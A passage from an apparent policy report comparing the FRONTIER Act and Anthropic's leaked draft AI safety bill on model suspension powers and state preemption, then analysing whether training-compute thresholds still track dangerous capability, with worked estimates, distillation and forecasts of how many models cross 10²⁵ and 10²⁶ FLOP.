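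Alder would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide the case. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

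No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The federal district court in Washington, DC could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, Alder could lose 45 days of sales without an ordinary court ever considering whether the order was justified.

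Even this power would do little about weights that were already public. The order would bind Alder, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier.

### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic also wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). It wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal. The Next Web described the same plan in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

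On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given some members of Congress a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed this and said the draft represented the June proposals. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document with three possible titles, an empty findings section and blanks in place of some penalties.

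Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and pay outside experts to assess their models. The two differ most over who checks the assessors and who can stop a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares them in detail.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, a figure that drew its own objections |
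| Size tiers | Three, based on revenue and AI spending | Two, with a revenue test of $500 million |
| Outside assessors | Commerce licenses them and approves their methods | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Frequency of assessment | At least every six months for the top tier | Every 180 days |
| New standards by regulation | Yes | No |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, DC, if Commerce asks |
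| Role of the court | Reviews a final order afterwards and gives Commerce some latitude | Decides before any suspension, "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| State laws it would block | Disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Similar rules, and also state orders suspending models because of catastrophic risk |

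Critics objected first to the evaluators. According to Hashim, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft forbade payments that depended on the result, but an evaluator would have little reason to be stricter than its rivals because it had no licence to lose and no official standard to meet.

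The rule on stopping a model drew more anger. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If an evaluator warned Commerce that Alder's model met this test, Commerce would still have to prepare its own detailed case and persuade a judge while Alder continued to sell the model.

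The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would probably consider that anyway, since the case would be about that harm, but explicitly requiring the judge to consider only the harm of a suspension could still affect a close case. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make court orders against models harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state courts from suspending models on these grounds.

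Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act. It had good provisions on company security and dealt with models that escape containment and with the risks of automating AI research.

### The fear of a hostile government

Anthropic's defence rests on more than commercial interest. The government had forced the company to withdraw two models in June, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported. An official who can suspend a company's main product without a judge's prior approval could also threaten to do so to make the company drop a lawsuit or accept a contract. The company might give in before anyone issued an order that a court could review.

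Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics over the weekend after the leak. He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the standard of proof could not be so high that nobody would ever use the power. He compared the draft to courts' ability to act quickly on urgent workplace dangers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger thezvi, who had defended SB 1047, quotes the reply at length.

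Mowshowitz replied that a court can issue a temporary order in a workplace case without first notifying the employer, which is close to suspending the activity and arguing about it later. He wanted AI cases to work the same way, with a quick court challenge afterwards. He took the risk of abuse seriously, including through threats, but thought that mistakes with frontier models might be impossible to undo. He also noted that in June the government had already stopped a model first and argued about it later, but had improvised the process, which he thought had damaged relations with allies.

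The fear of abuse is a good objection to parts of the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could impose a provisional order, appoint the officer who heard Alder's complaint and let the order lapse before any ordinary court reviewed it. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts and requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days. But a company might concede a lot to avoid losing a main product for 45 days.

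Anthropic's draft might not have protected it from the kind of action the Commerce Department took in June, when it used export controls. The News International reports that the draft barred every other department or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If he was right, a hostile official could have avoided the judge by using export controls again.

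The FRONTIER Act is stricter about this. Any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedure. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the procedure, and a developer could sue to block a restriction that did not comply. An official might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as an ordinary concern about exports. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

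ARI's version seems a better compromise than either bill because the government could act quickly but would have to justify a longer halt to a judge. Senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. If they did, the order would stay in force while the court made an expedited decision, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

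### What the states would lose

All three proposals would change what states can do, in very different ways. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would block state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. They could not set their own requirements for AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. This restriction would displace most of what California, New York and Illinois enacted.

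The bill would protect AI developers of every size from such state laws, although its own duties start at 10²⁶ operations. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, a state could not make its developer publish a risk assessment, and Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover it, so neither set of rules would apply until Congress acted. California's legislators had expected that they might need another law for dangerous smaller models.

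Preemption was an even bigger problem in Anthropic's draft, because Commerce could not have set new standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within the next year. Cimino answered that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the draft left states their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. He also argued that some members of Congress would not support a safety law unless it limited regulation somewhere else. If so, that is a reason to give up state rules in exchange for a strong federal law, but the critics complained that this one was weak.

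ARI would let a developer satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal one that covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still go further. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork but would not get a single national standard, which is what many of them want most from a federal law. The whole system ARI proposes would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

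### Where the bills stand

Anthropic soon said it would revise its draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino promised more precise language on preemption that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He was less specific about the burden of proof for stopping a model. The leaked version had no sponsor or bill number, so it remains a company's proposal.

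The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks from AI, according to The News International. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again in the next one.

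## Whether training compute shows which models are dangerous

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set different compute thresholds, but both start by counting operations, as do the EU AI Act, South Korea's act and all three state frontier laws. Such a threshold is useful only if the models above it are more likely to be dangerous than the models below it. There was good reason to think so in early 2024, but the link between compute and danger has since weakened because developers have found ways to make models more capable that add little or nothing to training compute.

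### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using training compute to identify models that may be dangerous. The argument has three links. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A model with a lower loss is usually more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it, and more people will depend on it. None of these links is perfect, and the errors add up. If each had a correlation of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

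They still prefer training compute as a first filter for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, early enough to protect the weights from thieves. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. They estimated in 2024 that renting chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a high threshold also spares most small developers. Compute is also hard to cheat on because, with a given training method, using less of it produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

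Because compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. By this standard, compute is a reasonable trigger for California's disclosure rules but a poor basis for refusing a licence.

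When GPT-4 was a leading model, the record supported compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written at that time, observed that the frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute".

### Hooker's case against

Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the model developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship was already breaking down. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credited better data and training methods for much of this progress.

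These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes as much compute as one with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. The leaderboard also compares newer models with older ones, which makes it good evidence that a fixed threshold will go out of date. But the model trained with more compute could still be the more capable of two released in the same month.

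Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. One, which resembles Google's complaint, is that a threshold treats two models alike even if only one refuses dangerous requests. A search tool or a longer context window, which lets a user give the model whole books at once, can make a model much more useful to an attacker with little or no extra training.

She also found problems with the threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, which President Biden set in a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. A model called xTrimoPGLM used about six times that many operations but did not appear much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data, even though the model might still learn a lot of biology.

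Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. If compute only decides which models get a closer look, including some harmless ones does little damage. But nobody would have to examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Both papers were written before reasoning models became standard, which made this problem more serious.

### What reasoning models changed

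Until 2024, developers spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training, the stage that teaches a model to predict text. Heim and Koessler estimated that later tuning used about 1% as much compute as pre-training in most cases, and recommended leaving it out when measuring training compute. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Its training relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The finished model reasons at length before it answers, and on many tasks it does better with more time, which uses more inference compute. A few months later OpenAI released o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics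 and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the smaller model was unlikely to have reached 10²⁶ operations in training.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates the saving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, found that the new techniques could reduce pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, though the figure is rough and depends on the test. Suppose that Alder, the large laboratory whose best model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, had used 1% of that after pre-training. With the new techniques it could match the model with

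(2.97 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10) + (0.03 × 10²⁶) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The new model would be about as capable as the old one. It would still be above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, but outperforms it on many useful tasks. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from what OpenAI did after pre-training.

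Training a much larger model would also have taken chips that OpenAI needed for customers and experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate that one such run would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months.

### How well compute tracks capability now

Training compute still gives a regulator some information about a model's capabilities. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that models with more training compute generally scored higher on difficult benchmarks. But nobody outside the companies had compute estimates for many of the best models, including o1, so the analysis left out the models that matter most for this argument.

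Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with release date as well as with compute. Newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods, so a simple correlation between compute and capability overstates the effect of compute.

By 2025, training compute had become only loosely related to capability among leading models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Over the same period, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform rival companies' best models.

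This matters for California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Leaked figures that Transformer reported suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and three times that is 6 × 10²⁵. So most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 were probably below the law's threshold. Exceptions include xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run.

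Epoch AI found that progress also clearly accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived, though mainly in mathematics and programming. Programming skill is directly useful for cyberattacks, but the finding is weaker evidence about biological weapons, where a computer can't check most of the work.

### Training after pre-training, and inference

Reinforcement learning is part of training, so a law that counts all training compute will include it. The European and Californian rules count the compute a developer uses to tune its own model. This is better than the count Heim and Koessler recommended, which would have left out the part of training that was about to matter most.

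Post-training's share of compute has grown quickly. By mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the technology firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. This is one company's coding model and may not be typical, but it shows that the old figure of 1% can be far too low.

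The growth may partly restore the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to the total. Developers would then have used up the gains that required little extra compute, and would again need much more compute to make much better models. Epoch AI expected this, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5. It also reports that leading laboratories said in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace for only one or two more years.

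Inference compute is a more lasting problem because the thresholds don't count it. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for screening, but insufficient without rules for what happens after training.

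Researchers disagree about how much of the danger comes from inference. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a threshold based on training compute misses most of what makes a reasoning model powerful. Epoch AI agreed with much of his argument but replied that the data on reinforcement learning were limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

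Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the final training runs, which a compute threshold mainly measures, used only a small share of the company's computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents is also growing faster than computing capacity as a whole, by 4.6 times in a year compared with 2.6 times.

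Developers also have less control over inference than over training. Alder decides how much compute goes into training, but a customer can pay for more attempts at a problem, and a criminal who has downloaded Birch's weights can run them for as long as he can pay for the computing. A model that fails a dangerous task on a $10 budget may succeed on a $10,000 one. Adding inference to the training total would not fix this, because the total would then depend on how popular the model was. It would make more sense to require developers to test their models with as much inference compute as a serious attacker could afford.

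### Why counting has become harder

A compute threshold is attractive largely because the number seems objective, but new training methods have made it less objective. Suppose a developer uses an older model to write practice problems and worked answers for training a new one. Whether the new model exceeds the threshold may depend on whether the law counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data. The European Commission counts it if the data is private, but another regulator could reasonably decide otherwise.

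Failed work raises a similar question. The Commission does not count failed experiments, but Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a developer tries an untested technique on the model it later releases and sees no improvement. The operations took place during that model's training but apparently did not make it more capable.

Continual learning would be more disruptive. If a model keeps adjusting its weights while people use it, every answer might count as training, and a modest model with enough customers would eventually cross any threshold. Counting only the compute spent on adjusting the weights would avoid this, but somebody would have to separate it from the compute spent on ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model above the threshold might discover a much more efficient design for its successor. The successor might be more dangerous and still fall below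 the threshold.

Outside checks have become less reliable too. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their peak speed during pre-training but only 5 to 20% during reinforcement learning, when they spend much of their time generating answers. Take 20,000 H800 chips running reinforcement learning for about 104 days, or 50 million chip-hours. At 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is

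- at 5% of peak speed, 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold
- at 20% of peak speed, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above it.

Alder would know which figure was right, but a cloud company that saw only the chip-hours might not. The cloud company could also have trouble telling this kind of training from ordinary customer use, since the chips generate answers in both cases.

When developers publish too little about training compute, outsiders sometimes have to infer it from a model's capability. To find models that might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores as high as those of models already known to exceed it. This is a sensible way to build a database, but it would be circular for a regulator that uses compute to estimate capability, because the compute estimate would itself be based on capability.

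*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that a threshold also gives developers another reason to use less compute. This effect is probably minor, because a company that can save tens of millions of dollars on a training run will try to do so whatever the law requires.

### Other ways to choose

After his veto, Newsom convened an expert group, which compared the alternatives in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report considers when a developer can know the relevant number, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

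| Trigger | When the developer knows | How outsiders can check | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Chip records, with growing uncertainty | Using less compute, or counting less of it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Once there is a model to test | By repeating the tests, if they have access | Testing little or badly |
| General performance close to the best models | After comparing the model with its rivals | By running public benchmarks | Scoring just below the cut-off |
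| Number of users | After release | Company records, though nobody can fully count users of downloaded weights | Counting users narrowly |
| Compute first, then tests | Before training for the duty to test, afterwards for the rest | By both methods | Staying below the compute threshold, where no test is due |

Capability tests are the most direct measure of danger. For example, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software is more relevant to the risk of cyberattacks than a count of the operations used to train it. But if a bad result brings expensive duties, a developer has an incentive not to test, or to run a weak test, such as one that gives the model too little time to reason. Legislators can address this by making testing compulsory and having outsiders do some of it, but they then need another trigger to decide who must test.

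Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper arguing that governments should be able to pause AI development, rejects tests as the main trigger for this reason. The paper is right that a compute threshold can cover a model whose dangers nobody has identified, but the threshold doesn't identify those dangers, and a small model can also have unknown dangers.

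*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by general performance no more than a year behind the best. This avoids the problem of reasoning models, since it doesn't matter how a developer achieved the performance. But the cut-off moves with the field, so if progress slows, last year's best model is nearly as good as this year's and very few systems qualify. The definition can also miss a specialised model that is very good at biology but poor at most other things. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that separate triggers could cover specific dangers.

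The number of users is a better guide than training compute to how much damage an ordinary fault could do. The EU includes it in the criteria for designating a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users. User numbers are nearly useless for judging the risk of biological weapons, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

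Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would adjust automatically as training compute changed. But it would select the same share of models each year, whether or not any were dangerous, and many small releases could push ordinary models into the top group. An index would be harder to evade than a single measure, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and developers would find it harder to predict whether the law covered them.

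Bommasani and colleagues conclude that thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". They suggest that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter, and they want a way to replace the measure as well as update the number. In general, they advise matching the trigger to the law's purpose. For example, the trigger would be test results in a law meant to prevent misuse, and could be revenue in one meant to protect start-ups.

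SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, applies its main duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This follows the wording of the advice but does little about the weakness of compute as a measure of danger. The revenue test can exempt a company like Birch, but it cannot extend those duties to a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

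Adding a capability test after the compute filter has the same limitation. The test can exempt harmless models from strict duties, but it is never applied to the models that the filter left out. A law that covered any model exceeding either a compute threshold or a capability threshold would include them, but it would require testing many more models. A reasonable compromise is to require basic tests above a fairly low compute threshold, base stricter duties on the results, and allow the regulator to add models that fall below the threshold.

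The EU comes closest to this, because the Commission can designate a model at any level of compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the Act's word "presumption" implies, because officials need some way to decide which models to examine. The AI Office has a small staff and will find it hard to examine many models below the threshold.

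### What would settle the question

The existing data mostly compare compute with general benchmarks and leave out many of the best models. A better study would cover all the significant models released in one year, above and below 10²⁵ FLOP, and obtain the true compute figures from their developers in confidence. Independent testers would then give each model the same tests for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control. The testers would remove the safeguards where possible and allow as much inference compute as a well-funded attacker could buy.

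Suppose the study covered 240 models, 40 of them above the threshold, and found eight that were dangerous. If all eight were among the 40, compute would have worked well as a filter, even though most of the models it selected were harmless. Regulators could have skipped the other 200 without missing a dangerous one. If three of the eight were below the threshold, legislators would need to lower it or add another trigger. The result would hold only for the dangers tested and that year's methods, so somebody would have to repeat the study. The Commission could use its existing powers to start with the models sold in Europe.

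## How fast cheaper models catch up, and how many a fixed threshold then covers

Even a reliable study of this year's models would soon be out of date. Developers keep learning to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold can come to miss models with dangerous abilities. They also use more compute each year, so the same threshold can come to cover ordinary models.

The fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate only the largest developers, because such rules help only while dangerous abilities stay with those companies. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that competitors usually took one or two years to catch up.

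### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The middle of that range, in multiplicative terms, is about threefold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes

log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

Suppose a developer first reaches some dangerous ability in January 2027 with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀ 3, or about 2.1 years, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough by early 2029.

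| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 47 months | December 2030 |
| 3 times | 25 months | February 2029 |
| 5.3 times | 17 months | Mid-2028 |

A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would start to miss models with this ability almost immediately, as soon as somebody found a slightly more efficient method. A threshold of 10²⁵ would keep covering them for one and a half to four years. This is the best argument for setting the threshold well below the leading models.

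Progress is unlikely to be this smooth. The training methods behind reasoning models cut the pre-training compute needed for some tasks roughly tenfold in one step, about two years of progress at the threefold rate. The estimates also describe general ability. The compute needed for a particular skill might fall more slowly if the skill depends on scarce laboratory data, or faster if a computer can check the results, as it can when a model looks for flaws in software.

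### How far the followers trail

Well-funded competitors catch up sooner than the table implies. The strongest open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by months. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged about three months for open-weight models, and about seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Those averages cover different models and are now about a year old.

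The gap is short partly because a large competitor can use about as much compute as the leader did, a little later, without waiting for training to get cheaper. By mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that training had taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, both more than its estimate for GPT-4. Rules on large developers can cover competitors like these when they sell in the regulating country, but such rules do much less about a foreign model whose weights anyone can download.

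A small company cannot match the leader's spending, so it has to wait for better methods or find a shortcut.

### Distillation

The best-known shortcut is distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers (often with the reasoning behind them), and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. This is far cheaper than repeating the long search that found those answers, which the stronger model's developer has already paid for.

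Suppose a start-up has trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then collects a million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each and trains on them once. By the usual formula this adds

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about 0.01% of the total. The model might improve a great deal, but a regulator watching the compute would see almost no change.

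Legislators could deal with this by covering distilled models explicitly. New York's original RAISE Act did so, but the March 2026 amendments removed the provision, according to Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

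Outsiders cannot see what data Chinese companies used, so it is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. A company that relied mainly on copying a stronger model's answers would have less reason to worry about losing chips. Distillation also works only for questions the stronger model will answer, so it is a poor way to copy an ability that the model's safeguards block.

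Anthropic wants developers to have a channel for reporting distillation attacks to the government and to one another. That could help companies spot customers who send suspiciously many questions. It would not help with a model like Birch's, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can collect as many answers as they like without Birch knowing.

### How many models are above the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and could not rule out another 22. Twelve developers made the 33 identified models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, but the list also includes Saudi Aramco and two start-ups, Inflection and Mistral. Inflection reported reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023.

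The count is sensitive to small errors. Six of the 33 models are within 30% of the threshold, the margin of error that the Commission allows developers. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 foundation models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If the count grew steadily from 33 to those figures, it would be roughly 50 to 85 today. The Commission treats a lower level, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign of a general-purpose model, and The Stack reported in 2025 how many models exceeded it.

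| Threshold | Models identified by mid-2025 | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 201, and possibly 126 more | |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2, one of them a speculative estimate | About 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030 |

Epoch AI's report forecasts 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. People who argue about thresholds often cite these numbers, but they are the middle of a wide range. The report's cautious scenario has 10 models above the threshold by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while its most aggressive one has 80 and 528.

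The forecasts also count only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and they treat all versions built on one large training run as a single model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one, for example, because R1 is V3 with further training. A law that required a report for each substantially modified version would therefore produce many more reports than the number of models forecast.

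The middle forecast may also be too high, because it assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run it had listed by mid-2026, for Grok 4, was only slightly bigger. Companies may have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs. But some of the slowdown is probably real, since developers found that they could improve models more cheaply after pre-training.

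Even with slower growth, the largest models would far exceed a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest at the time of writing. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times California's threshold. In the middle forecast, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be about average among the notable models of 2030. A regulator would then need many more staff or a different threshold.

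### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, applied this argument to Anthropic's draft bill the day after it leaked. In a post on X, he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he raised the issue again on 30 November, and puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

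Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection and Mistral did so years ago, and such training runs are getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for one cost about $7 million. Epoch AI expects chip performance per dollar to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If rents fall at the same rate, the same run will cost about $2 million by the end of 2028.

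"Most of Silicon Valley" is still a large exaggeration. Most AI start-ups build on other companies' models and never pay for a training run of this size. The 33 models on the 2025 list came from 12 developers, an average of nearly three each. At the same ratio, the 103 to 306 models forecast for 2028 would come from about 40 to 110 developers worldwide, many of them large companies or outside the United States.

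The framework Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply "only" to such companies. Under the framework, a start-up could train a model above the compute threshold every month without being covered, as long as it stayed below both financial thresholds.

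It is less clear whether the leaked draft would cover start-ups. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, but the draft has two tiers, with a revenue test of $500 million. If the lower tier has no financial test, as in California, start-ups above the 10²⁵ threshold would have some duties, while the heavier ones would fall on larger companies. Sacks would then be right that the bill covered start-ups, but much less right about the harm it would do. Anthropic could remove the doubt by writing the framework's financial tests into both tiers.

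His question about the frontier also assumes that regulators can safely ignore a model once better ones exist. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 is about as capable as one that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP in November 2024, more than any publicly known model had used by then. If a model of that ability was dangerous in 2024, it is just as dangerous now that a start-up can build it, unless defences have improved. If it was harmless, the threshold is too low. Developers have sold models of roughly this ability since early 2025, so regulators can look for evidence of what people have done with them.

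### Which way should the threshold move?

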